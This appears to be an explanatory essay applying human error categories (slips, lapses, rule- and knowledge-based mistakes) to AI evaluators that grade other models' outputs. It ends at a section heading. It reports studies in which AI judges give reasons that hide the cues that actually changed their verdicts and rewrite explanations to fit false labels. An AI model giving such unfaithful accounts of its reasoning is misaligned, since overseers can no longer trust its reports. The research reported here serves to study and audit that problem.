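# Slips, Lapses and Mistakes: Human Error Categories Applied to AI Evaluators

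## The human error categories and the work of an AI evaluator

Psychologists who study human error often sort errors by the mental process that failed. The best-known scheme has four categories. In a slip, a person carries out a sound plan wrongly. In a lapse, the person forgets a step they meant to take. A rule-based mistake is a wrong plan that comes from applying a good rule in the wrong case or applying a bad one. A knowledge-based mistake is a wrong plan that a person makes in an unfamiliar situation, where no stored rule fits and they have to reason from a mental model of how the thing in front of them works. Donald Norman, Jens Rasmussen and James Reason developed these distinctions in the 1970s and 1980s, drawing on everyday blunders, technicians at work and accidents in nuclear power stations. Teachers of patient safety and writers on aviation safety still use them.

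AI evaluators are language models that grade, compare or check the output of other models. A common remedy for their errors is to let them reason for longer before they answer. If the human error categories apply to AI evaluators, this remedy should work better on some errors than on others. No published study appears to have sorted the wrong verdicts of AI evaluators into the four categories, so the case for applying them relies on indirect evidence, mainly from studies of human reviewers and experiments that vary how long an evaluator reasons.

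### What an AI evaluator does

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers now hand much of the work to models. These evaluators rank competing systems, supply the reward signal for training new ones, and pick the best of several candidate answers, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues describe in *JudgeBench* (2024). An evaluator's output, or verdict, usually takes one of three forms. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator reads two answers and names the better one. In correctness grading, it reads a single answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". In scoring, it gives a number, often from 1 to 5, for overall quality or a narrower quality such as coherence.

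Evaluators also differ in the information they are given. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models a question, a correct reference answer and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Much of grading with a reference answer is comparing the solution to it, whereas an evaluator without one has to decide for itself what is correct. One of the judges that Tan and colleagues tested names the answer it prefers, while another first writes its own reference answer and then analyzes both candidate answers.

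Deliberation is the reasoning text that an evaluator produces before its verdict. Researchers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *SLMJury*, by Laddha and colleagues, compared a budget of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, with a budget of 8,192. *Reasoning Is Not Free*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested models that have a reasoning mode with that mode on and off. Switching the mode within one model is the cleaner design, because the quick prompt in *SLMJury* also told the judge to look only at the final answer. Its two conditions therefore differ in instructions as well as token limit, which makes it harder to tell which kind of error the extra tokens removed.

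Three test sets recur in this research:

- RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RewardBench*, consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, and guessing yields 50%.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains the evaluator must find one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%.
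- JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, one answer objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a judge that reverses its choice gets no credit.

Because JudgeBench tests each pair of responses in both orders, the chance score depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, while one that picked a response at random and kept that choice after the swap would score 50%.

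All these figures measure whether verdicts are right. A wrong verdict lowers the score by the same amount whatever its cause, but the psychologists wanted to identify the causes.

### Slips and mistakes

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one example, Norman wants to drive from the university to the fish store. The route is the same as the route home except for one turn. If the memory of that turn is not active enough when the car gets there, the habit of driving home takes over, and Norman ends up at home instead of at the store.

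The explanation relies on schemas, organized units of memory that can control action. An intention activates a high-level schema, which activates lower-level ones for the parts of the task. Each of these fires when the situation matches its conditions closely enough. A very active schema can fire on a rough match, which is why strong habits intrude where they do not belong. Errors can occur while the intention forms, while the schemas become active, or when they fire.

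Norman took the person's goals as given. His classification mentions errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems only to distinguish them from slips, and these errors make up most of what psychologists now call mistakes. His later article, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, says that a computer user has made a slip when the intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. An error is therefore a slip if what the person was trying to do would have worked, and a mistake if they did exactly what they set out to do and it still failed.

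Lapses were at first classed as slips, and Norman's 1981 list of slips includes forgetting an intention and skipping a step. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, credits Norman with separating the two a few years later. In Panko's account, a slip is an error in the action itself, such as typing the wrong number, while a lapse happens inside the head and is typically a failure of memory.

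The line between slips and mistakes is less firm than it looks. Norman counts "mode errors" as slips. In his example, a user of an experimental text editor tries to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the editor is in command mode. The editor treats the letters as commands, destroys the manuscript, and leaves no way to undo the damage. The user pressed the intended keys but misread the situation, which sounds a good deal like a mistake.

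*Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of King Saud University lecture slides on Reason's system, describes several nuclear accidents. At Oyster Creek in 1979, an operator who meant to close valves A and E also closed B and C. This slip shut off natural circulation to the reactor core. The crew then read a water level of 160.8 inches in the outer ring of the vessel and took it for the level inside the shroud around the fuel. The two levels are usually the same, but because the valves were closed, the water inside stood only 56 inches above the fuel. A low-water alarm started three minutes into the event and kept sounding, but the crew didn't find the error until about 30 minutes later.

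Misjudging the state of the plant was a mistake, but it also resembled a slip, because a habit of interpretation that nearly always worked had taken over in a rare case where it did not. Reason called such habits "strong but wrong". The resulting errors fit neither category well, and Reason found the missing distinction in Rasmussen's work.

### Rasmussen's three levels

Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, studied experienced electricians tracking down faults. Panko recounts that much of the time they used practiced skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When those were not enough, they turned to rules they had picked up over the years, such as checking first whether the device has power. When the rules were not enough either, they used what they knew about the device and about electronics in general.

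In 1983 Rasmussen described the three levels of performance in general terms. Skill-based behavior, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly and without conscious control once a person has decided to act, and the person usually cannot explain how they do it. In rule-based behavior, the person follows a stored sequence of actions, which they may have learned from experience, a colleague or written instructions, and can normally state. Knowledge-based behavior begins when the situation is unfamiliar and the person has no procedure for it. They then have to state the goal explicitly, think of possible plans, and test them against a mental model. People do good work at all three levels. The boundary between skill-based and rule-based behavior is not sharp, because it shifts with training and with how closely the person is paying attention.

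The levels differ in how a person uses information. Rasmussen distinguished signals, signs and symbols, and showed how the same flow meter reading can serve as any of them, depending on the operator's purpose and expectations. An operator who keeps the needle on a set point treats the reading as a signal, a continuous quantity to track by hand and eye. An operator can also treat it as a sign, which calls up a stored response. When the valve is closed, for example, one reading means that all is well and another means that the meter needs recalibrating. If the odd reading persists after recalibration, no rule covers it, and the operator has to work out what is happening in the pipe, which could be leaking. The reading is then a symbol, a piece of information about how the system works that a person can reason with.

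Rasmussen used testimony to Congress about the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to show that moving from signs to symbols is difficult under pressure. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that its switch was set to "closed". One of the operators, Frederick, saw a high water level in the pressurizer and concluded that the system held too much water, because that was what such a reading meant in the emergency procedures. Those procedures covered the accidents that the designers had anticipated, and this was not one of them. "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications," Frederick told the committee. Another operator, Faust, described the crew going through several procedures in search of one that fitted, but nobody had written a procedure for this accident.

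Frederick's gauge worked as a sign because it selected a procedure. As a symbol, it would have been one of several clues about where the water was. For a grader, a line of algebra in a student's solution can work as a sign that triggers a familiar check, or as a symbol, a claim about the world that the grader has to test.

### How Reason joined the two

Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System, published in 1990, places Norman's slips and lapses at the skill-based level and divides mistakes between the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Reason's definition of error, quoted in full in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, covers any occasion on which "a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome", provided that the failure is not due to chance. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's memoir,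 repeats two examples of the role of chance. Someone hit by falling space debris while crossing the street has failed to cross but has made no error. A golfer who slices a ball into a tree and sees it bounce onto the green has reached the goal without playing well. Similarly, an AI evaluator that misreads a solution but still reaches the right verdict gets full marks on a benchmark.

Reason defines slips and lapses as failures to execute or store a sequence of actions, and mistakes as failures of judgment or inference in choosing a goal or the means to it. Either kind of error can occur with or without the other, so one episode can contain both, as Oyster Creek did.

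The system describes a person moving through the levels in order. They begin with routine action, which is mostly automatic, and occasionally check on it. *GEMS*, a set of lecture notes by Johnson, gives the two questions each check has to answer: are the actions going according to plan, and will the plan still achieve the outcome? Slips and lapses arise when this monitoring fails. A person may miss a check just as a habit is about to take over, as on the drive to the fish store. Too much attention also causes errors, because someone who interrupts a smooth routine to check on it can lose their place and then skip or repeat a step.

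If a check turns up a problem, the person looks for a stored rule. They match features of the situation to a known pattern and conclude that "if the situation is this, then the system is in that state", and "if the system is in that state, do this". They try the remedy and, if the problem persists, try another rule. Johnson notes that people prefer rules, even wrong ones, to the effort of reasoning things out. When several rules compete, one that has often worked before has an advantage, whether or not it fits the present case. Rule-based mistakes arise in this process, either because the person applies a good rule to the first exception they have ever met or because the rule was bad from the start.

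The person moves to the knowledge-based level only when the loop fails to give a satisfactory answer. At this level they work from a mental model, try something, see how far the outcome falls short of the goal, and adjust. They can hold only part of a complex problem in mind at once. They also tend to favor evidence for the theory they already have and to be overconfident in it. Their errors take many forms and are harder to predict than the strong-but-wrong errors that come from habits and rules.

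Each move to a higher level depends on noticing something. A person in routine action has to notice that there is a problem, and a person following rules has to notice that the rules have not solved it. A wrong rule that delivers a plausible answer sets off neither alarm, and the person stops there, satisfied. (How common each type of error is, and how often people catch it, are separate questions, on which the types differ a great deal.)

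Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives a medical case for each category:

| Category | What fails | Level | Medical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Carrying out the plan | Skill-based | A physician writes 5 milligrams on a prescription where 0.5 was meant |
| Lapse | Remembering a step | Skill-based | A nurse gives a dose late |
| Rule-based mistake | The choice of rule, or the rule itself | Rule-based | A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble |
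| Knowledge-based mistake | Reasoning where no rule is available | Knowledge-based | A junior doctor leaves the dose unadjusted, unaware that kidney disease calls for a lower one |

The two antibiotic cases are instructive because the drug and the patient's condition are the same and the dose is wrong both times, so only the cause differs. The junior doctor's case does not quite fit the scheme. According to King Saud University's slides, a person who makes either kind of mistake is aware that there is a problem to solve, but the junior doctor is not aware of one. People can lack a fact without noticing, which will matter for graders.

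### One wrong verdict, told four ways

A physics problem shows the same thing in an AI evaluator. A uniform solid ball starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a ramp 1.75 meters high. How fast is it moving at the bottom if gravitational acceleration, g, is 10 m/s²?

The ball's energy at the top, mgh, turns partly into forward motion and partly into spin. For a solid ball of mass m moving at speed v, the energy of forward motion is ½mv² and the energy of spin is ⅕mv². Setting mgh equal to their sum gives v = √(10gh/7), which is 5.0 m/s. A student model wrongly leaves out the spin and writes mgh = ½mv². Its arithmetic from there is right, giving v = √(2gh) = √35, or 5.9 m/s. An evaluator with no reference answer reads the solution and marks it correct.

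The grader may have made a slip. In that case, it compares the energy at the top with the energy at the bottom, remembers to include the spin, works out 5.0 m/s, sees that the student has 5.9, and then writes "correct". Its standard and finding were right, but it wrote the wrong verdict, like the physician who meant 0.5 and wrote 5.

The error could also have been a lapse. The grader's plan is to check the student's arithmetic and then check that the energy equation leaves nothing out. The arithmetic is correct, since √35 is about 5.9. The grader notes this and gives its verdict without checking the equation. It would have answered yes if asked whether a rolling ball has rotational energy.

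A grader can carry out its plan exactly and still fail because the plan came from the wrong rule. One good rule is that an object that starts from rest and drops through a height h without losing energy reaches a speed of √(2gh). It holds for a falling stone and for a block sliding down a frictionless slope, and textbooks are full of such problems. Here the words "from rest" and "height" prompt the grader to apply the rule, and it gets 5.9, which matches the student's answer. This is a rule-based mistake, caused by a strong-but-wrong rule.

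The grader would make a knowledge-based mistake here only if rolling bodies were new to it, which is unlikely for current models because they know this textbook case well. Such a grader finds no stored rule that seems to fit, so it has to reason through the problem. It correctly notes that friction takes no energy away because the ball does not slide, but wrongly infers that all the energy the ball had at the top must reappear as forward motion. The student's equation agrees with that inference. The grader may have made this error because it has the concept of rotational energy but failed to work out that it applies here, or because it lacks the concept altogether.

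Words like "plan" and "remember" come from the study of people, and whether a machine has anything that deserves to be called an intention is a separate question. Either way, the verdict is the same word in all four versions. A reference answer would have partly distinguished them. Printing 5.0 m/s beside the student's 5.9 would have shown a discrepancy to the graders that misapplied a rule, forgot a check or reasoned from a faulty model. It would not have helped the grader that had already found the discrepancy and then wrote the wrong word.

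Researchers who study human error have also met this difficulty. Panko points out that Rasmussen watched his electricians while they worked, whereas researchers who study spreadsheet errors usually have only the finished spreadsheet. Panko doubts that anyone could tell from the finished product whether its maker was following a rule or reasoning from knowledge. AI researchers are in the same position when an evaluator gives only a one-word verdict. A page of deliberation gives them more evidence, to the extent that the text reflects what produced the verdict.

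The measured effects of deliberation are uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped judges most in mathematics and coding but did little on knowledge and safety questions, where it sometimes made verdicts worse. Of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues tested with both quick verdicts and long reasoning, 8 graded mathematics more accurately with the quick verdict, and 8 did better with long reasoning on general tasks such as commonsense inference. Those judges had the reference answer, so grading mathematics was close to comparing two numbers, which may partly explain why the two studies differ on mathematics. The subject of a question is evidently a poor guide to whether more reasoning will help. The type of error might be a better one, although all four physics graders score zero on a benchmark.

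## Whether categories built on human intention can apply to a machine

Norman defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, so it is hard to see how a language model could make one. Step by step, the objection is:

1. A slip is a departure from what the agent intended to do.
2. Nothing can depart from an intention that it does not have.
3. A language model may have no intentions.
4. If it has none, it cannot slip.

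The same objection applies to lapses, since a lapse is the omission of a step that the person meant to take. It also applies to all four categories as a whole, because Reason's definition of error covers only planned activities with an intended outcome.

Applying the category of mistakes to a machine is easier to defend, though. A satellite navigation system with an old map may send a driver toward a bridge that no longer exists. The route is a bad plan for reaching the driver's destination, whether or not the device wants to get there. For an error to be a slip, the device must have a plan of its own that its output fails to match. The navigation system has one in a modest sense, because it stores the route. If the stored route turns right and the loudspeaker plays "turn left", an engineer can compare the two.

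The engineer's comparison requires only a record of the plan that is separate from the action, so it works whether or not the device has a mind. A language model has no stored route that anyone can simply look up, so a defender of the categories must compare the verdict with something else. This could be the written rubric, the plan an evaluator states in its reasoning text, or the verdict it gives most often over repeated runs.

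### Stand-ins for an intention

A rubric is the list of criteria that a developer gives an evaluator. It exists before the verdict and anyone can read it, but it records what the developer wanted, and the evaluator may have applied a different standard. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that replaced the rubric with a general norm about matching the user's language, rewarding an answer for being in English because the prompt was in English. Another judge marked a requirement as met because a row gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion, but it overlooked the fields that the rubric required. Both verdicts departed from the rubric, but the first looks like a rule-based mistake and the second looks more like a lapse. The rubric was supposed to preserve this distinction, which would be lost if every departure from it were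 called a slip.

Reasoning text is closer to a plan. If the physics grader had written that it would check the energy equation and then skipped the check, the omission would look like a lapse, provided the text is connected to the process that produced the verdict.

An AI judge's stated reasons often have little to do with what influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. In one test, the labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing, also without mentioning them. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on the factual questions, and still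 shifted by 37 and 32 points. These are older models. The output format also put the choice before a short reason, so the reasons may have been justifications written afterwards rather than deliberation.

Models that reason before they answer leave a fuller record. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint added to the prompt, such as an answer the user seemed to favor. When the hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. Anyone who reads only an evaluator's closing explanation may therefore miss most of the evidence, although Young's models were answering questions rather than grading.

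An explanation can also change while the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare a language model's summary of a document with one from an older extractive system, which copies sentences from the source. The judges saw each pair without labels and again with the labels reversed. For pairs on which the verdict did not change, the researchers measured how far the wording of the explanation moved toward the false labels, and they found substantial rationalization. It fell markedly when the judge had to write down its evidence on each criterion, with quotations, and could not edit those notes before scoring. Such notes are an evaluator's closest equivalent to the navigation system's stored route.

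How far the text drives the answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by small open models, planted an error in one step, cut the text off there and made the model continue. If the written steps determine the answer, the error should carry through to it. With Gemma 2 9B, it did so in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The planted errors were of different kinds, but that explains little of the gap, because numerical errors like those in the grade-school problems carried through 64.5% of the time on harder multistep arithmetic. On easy problems, the model mostly reached the right answer whatever the altered step said. This is awkward for anyone hoping to diagnose slips from reasoning text, since people make slips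 mainly in routine work, and routine work is where the text seems to matter least. (The experiment also leaves open whether the text reports the model's internal computation, which is a different question from whether it constrains the answer.)

The last candidate for an evaluator's intention is its most frequent verdict. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If an evaluator marks a solution wrong in nine runs out of ten and correct in the tenth, this method counts the tenth verdict as a slip. Majority voting relies on much the same idea. The method fails if a habit overrides the intention every time. If Norman had ended up at home on every trip to the fish store, it would count home as his intended destination.

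Stable errors are common in AI evaluators. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a planted error, and showed each pair in both orders. The published scores on 139 especially hard pairs imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge, chose the flawed answer in both orders on 26 pairs and changed its choice with the order on 14. For GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate, the counts were 51 and 34. Swapping the order is not the same as repeating the run, but a judge that picks the flawed answer in both positions will probably pick it again. Its majority verdict would then be wrong, and the count of verdicts would not show whether the cause was a habit, a bad rule or a missing fact. A developer can also turn the randomness off, as Li and colleagues did where the model allowed it, but then there is only one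 verdict and no majority to compare it with.

### Categories as patterns of response

Each stand-in for intention plays part of the role of an intention, but none can separate slips from mistakes on its own. The alternative is to define the categories by how errors behave under testing, without reference to intention.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, similarly sort the errors of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. Their categories, adapted from research on human performance, are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. In their example, an agent adding a payment service to a website fails at observation if it overlooks an existing part of the code and so plans a duplicate, and at execution if it leaves out error handling while writing the code. Ezell and colleagues call these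 errors an "analytic category". Investigators can use the labels to form hypotheses about what went wrong without assuming that the agent has a human-like mental state. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, likewise separates decision-level from execution-level failures, a distinction close to the one between mistakes and slips.

*Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) relates Rasmussen's skill-, rule- and knowledge-based levels of reasoning to expertise and uncertainty, so that designers from different backgrounds can think about how to divide work between autonomous systems and people. Used this way, the levels help to describe what a job demands, whether a person or a machine does it. According to *Rasmussen (1983)*, a summary of the article that set out the levels, the decisive test of rule-based behavior is whether people can state their rule. This test works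 less well for a language model, which can state almost any rule, including rules that played no part in its verdict.

For AI evaluators, four tests can take over some of the work that intention does in the human scheme:

| Test | What the tester does | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Gives the same prompt several times with the randomness left on | An error that comes and goes points to faulty execution, and one that keeps returning points to a faulty plan or standard |
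| Ask for a solution | Has the evaluator solve the problem without seeing the answer it graded | A correct solution means that the evaluator had what it needed to grade correctly |
| Supply the fact | Adds one relevant fact to the prompt | If the verdict becomes right, the fact was missing or the evaluator had failed to use it |
| Change a surface cue | Alters a label, the order, the length or the style, and leaves the substance alone | If the verdict changes, it depended on the cue |

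A slip is an error by an evaluator that can solve the problem itself and usually gives the right verdict when the run is repeated. In a lapse, the evaluator leaves out a fact or step that it can state when asked directly, and a reminder corrects the verdict. A rule-based mistake recurs until the tester changes the feature that triggers the rule. In a knowledge-based mistake, the evaluator cannot solve the problem itself. Supplying a fact helps if the evaluator lacked it but does little if the reasoning was at fault.

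Real errors will not always be this easy to classify. The physics grader that used the falling-stone formula would probably use it again when asked to solve the problem itself, and get 5.9 meters per second. That failure would look like ignorance of rotational energy, even though the grader would answer a direct question about it correctly.

The test that supplies a fact also needs a control, because extra material can change verdicts for the wrong reason. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a plausible but wrong source raised a judge's false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, without helping it find more real errors. A judge that starts calling more answers wrong will get some verdicts right by accident. A tester should compare the relevant fact with a placebo, such as an irrelevant passage of the same length, and try both on cases the judge got right as well as cases it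 got wrong.

Defining categories by tests also risks being circular. If a slip is defined as an error that goes away when the run is repeated, then showing that repetition removes slips is not a discovery. The categories are useful only if errors sorted by these tests also differ in some other way, such as how they change when the evaluator can deliberate longer.

### How reliably anyone can classify an error

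All of this assumes that two people applying the definitions to the same error will classify it the same way. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) treats agreement between raters as a "litmus test" for any scheme of error types. Panko also asks whether the scheme's distinctions make any practical difference and whether raters can apply it to finished work. Errors of planning and memory leave few traces in finished work, as Panko notes in the paper on spreadsheet taxonomy.

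Researchers who classify AI errors run into the same limit. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose about 7,000 failures by 83 models and build a list of 17 categories, including computation errors, factual errors and missing required elements. They focused on tasks whose outputs contain some explanation, because a bare label gives too little to diagnose. To check the categories, they showed another model errors, each with its assigned category and a random alternative, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This is an easy test, since a random alternative will often be plainly wrong. It does not show that two raters would independently choose the same category out of 17. Many of the categories also describe the output rather than its cause. A model that leaves out a required element may have lost track of it or may never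 have understood that it was required. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) similarly distinguishes the labels researchers give errors from the hidden failure modes behind them, and treats the labels as a noisy proxy.

People can agree very closely when the definitions are precise. In Jia and Mu's experiment, two annotators independently sorted 500 continuations by whether the model had ignored the planted error, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. They agreed on 97.4%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they were judging the response to a known error, which is easier than working out where an unplanned one came from.

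Automated classification was far less stable. Jia and Mu gave a model four versions of the instructions for telling ignored errors from corrected ones. On the same 15,336 continuations, the model classed 4.0% as ignored under one version and 89.2% under another. Young describes an earlier comparison of three automated methods for deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. If a model is used to sort evaluators' errors into slips and lapses, the proportions will probably depend heavily on the prompt, so a person should check a sample by hand.

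Panko requires that distinctions make a practical difference, which favors sorting errors by cause. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working AI agent system, first cataloged failures by where they occurred. The operators dropped this catalog because the same mechanisms kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Once they sorted failures by mechanism, a single defense could protect every job. But the only raters were a human operator and an AI collaborator, the two best placed to know the causes, so the study has no measure of agreement.

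Raters are also handicapped by knowing how things turned out. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe an experiment in which anesthesiologists reviewed identical care with different outcomes. The anesthesiologists consistently rated the care as substandard when the patient had done badly and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. People who know an outcome also overestimate what others could have known beforehand. A rater who has just read the correct solution to the physics problem may find the missing spin term so obvious that they assume the grader forgot it, and record a lapse when the grader didn't know the term was needed. Running the tests before anyone guesses at the cause would reduce this risk.

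Woods and Cook have a more basic objection to "human error" as an explanation, which is that investigations tend to stop at that label when they should start there. In 1947, after investigators had blamed pilots for a series of military crashes, Fitts and Jones studied the cockpits and found that the design of displays and controls led pilots to misread instruments and operate the wrong control. Better design did more good than blaming the pilots. Similarly, when an AI judge changes its choice because two answers have swapped places, a developer who calls this a "slip" and moves on may never change how the prompt presents the answers. Woods and Cook do not reject error types altogether, however. They think that researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, although they consider the timing and number of errors very hard to predict. The four categories would have to support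 the same kind of prediction for AI evaluators.

No study appears to have sorted AI judges' errors into Reason's categories. Li and colleagues instead grouped verdicts by the kind of error planted in the answer, such as a fabricated fact or an omitted qualification. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well models remember users, reviewed two judges' errors by hand and recorded whether they were too harsh or too lenient. Of the errors that affected whether an answer counted as correct, 63.8% of POLLUX's were too harsh, while 76.6% of DeepSeek-R1's were too lenient. *OntoPret* (2025) does use Reason's categories, but it applies them to people whom a machine is observing, so that the machine can tell an accidental slip from a deliberate violation.

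### How human and machine errors compare

If machines went wrong in ways that people never do, human error categories would be a poor guide however carefully raters applied them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that machines largely do. Human errors cluster at the edge of what a person knows, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They also become more common with fatigue and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders write that language models make errors that seem random across subjects and are as confident when wrong as when right.

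The January 2025 essay also describes similarities between human and model errors. Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer, just as rewording a poll question changes people's answers. Models seem to favor names that were common in their training data, which may resemble the human tendency to say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models lose track of material in the middle of a long document. The essay gives no measurements of how randomly errors are distributed.

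*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine errors directly and found much more order in them. The study used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The researchers collected 6,261 distinct wrong answers from people and 4,166 from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter at three levels of reasoning effort.

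The researchers tried to explain each wrong answer by starting from a short program that carries out the correct rule. A language model proposed small edits, and they kept an edited program only if running it reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for 49.1% of the human wrong attempts they tried to model. For the machines, the share ranged from 51.5% to 62.8%, depending on the model and its effort setting. About half of both the human and machine errors therefore look like the consistent application of a rule close to the right one.

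In one puzzle, every shape should be colored blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colors the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that works on the first two examples but fails on the third. People and models both made this kind of error, basing a rule on the wrong feature. It accounted for 45.2% of the human errors that the programs explained, and for between 42.6% and 63.7% of the machine errors, depending on the model and setting. Both also tended to adopt rules that were simpler than the correct one or fitted only some of the examples. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, or settling for something good enough. It seems much like how a person in Reason's scheme stops at the first rule that seems to work.

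They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the programs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 on all the machine errors together and 0.68 to 0.77 on errors from the two settings that were less accurate than people. On errors from the two more accurate settings, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. The comparison used only 56 puzzles and rather crude features, so a finer analysis might still separate human and machine errors.

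People and models also often failed on different puzzles. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model setting, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Human performance is therefore a weak guide to where a model will fail, even if the model's errors resemble human ones.

The models in this study were solving puzzles rather than grading. A program that reproduces an answer does not show how the solver reached it, and more than one program often fitted the same answer. The researchers also filtered the human data to keep answers that were more likely to reflect conceptual errors than procedural ones. That filter probably removed many slips and lapses, so the resemblance between people and machines is mainly evidence about mistakes.

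## Slips: a sound standard carried out wrongly

The physics grader that found the student's speed was wrong and still wrote "correct" made a slip. People make errors like this when habit takes over while their attention is elsewhere. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, slips are most likely when someone is preoccupied or distracted during a routine task in familiar surroundings, and something about the plan or the surroundings has changed. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route they normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it was "not in my mind" that the bus was a double-decker.

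Freed and Remington's *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments* describes a computational model of such errors. To act correctly, the model has to retrieve a relevant fact from memory, which uses limited mental resources. If it doesn't retrieve the fact, it acts on a default assumption that is usually true. The bus driver's default would have been that the bus was low enough for the bridge.

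### Forms of slip

The University of New Mexico's *Taxonomy of Human Errors* outlines Reason's 1990 list of slips. Three of them are easy to imagine in a human reviewer.

In a capture, a stronger habit replaces the intended action. Reason puts about 40% of absent-minded slips in this group. An examiner who has just ticked thirty correct answers in a row might find a mistake in the next one and mean to put a cross, but tick it out of habit.

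In a perceptual confusion, a person accepts a rough match to what they expected to see. Train drivers who are used to a green light at a certain signal occasionally see a red one as green. A reviewer who has just calculated 5.0 might read a student's 5.9 as 5.0 for the same reason.

Interference mixes up two things that are active at once. In one of Reason's examples, from a 1711 magazine, a man was carrying an odd pebble to give to a friend. He took out his watch to check the time, and a little later threw the watch into the Thames and put the pebble in his pocket. Similarly, an examiner who has decided on 4 points for method and 2 for presentation could enter the two scores the wrong way round.

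### What a slip looks like in an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is not distracted by worries, so its errors may resemble human slips without sharing their cause. From the outside, a slip could look like a misread number, a score that contradicts the evaluator's written assessment, or different verdicts on the same input.

A misread number is easy to confirm if the judge writes down what it read. If the physics grader writes that the student's answer is 5.0 m/s, anyone can check this against the 5.9 in the solution.

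*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes an audit for contradictory verdicts. The auditor reads the judge's explanation for each rubric item and decides whether it supports the verdict. If the judge marked a requirement as met, the explanation must support every part of the requirement. If not, the explanation must identify at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. The audit also fails explanations that are too vague to justify the verdict, so its totals would overstate the number of slips.

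A judge whose score contradicts its own findings may be making a mistake rather than a slip. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI judges with expert graders of mathematics, describes two cases where the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too high a score. The paper attributes this to the judge's scoring policy rather than its ability to find errors, because the judge tended to be lenient when a solution followed a plausible path or reached the right conclusion. If this is right, the judge followed its standard and would probably over-score the same solution again.

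*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a different contradiction, in which judges scored two answers separately and then often made a head-to-head choice that didn't match those scores. The researchers think judges score answers on a poorly calibrated internal scale, which would again be a fault in the standard.

### How often evaluators contradict themselves

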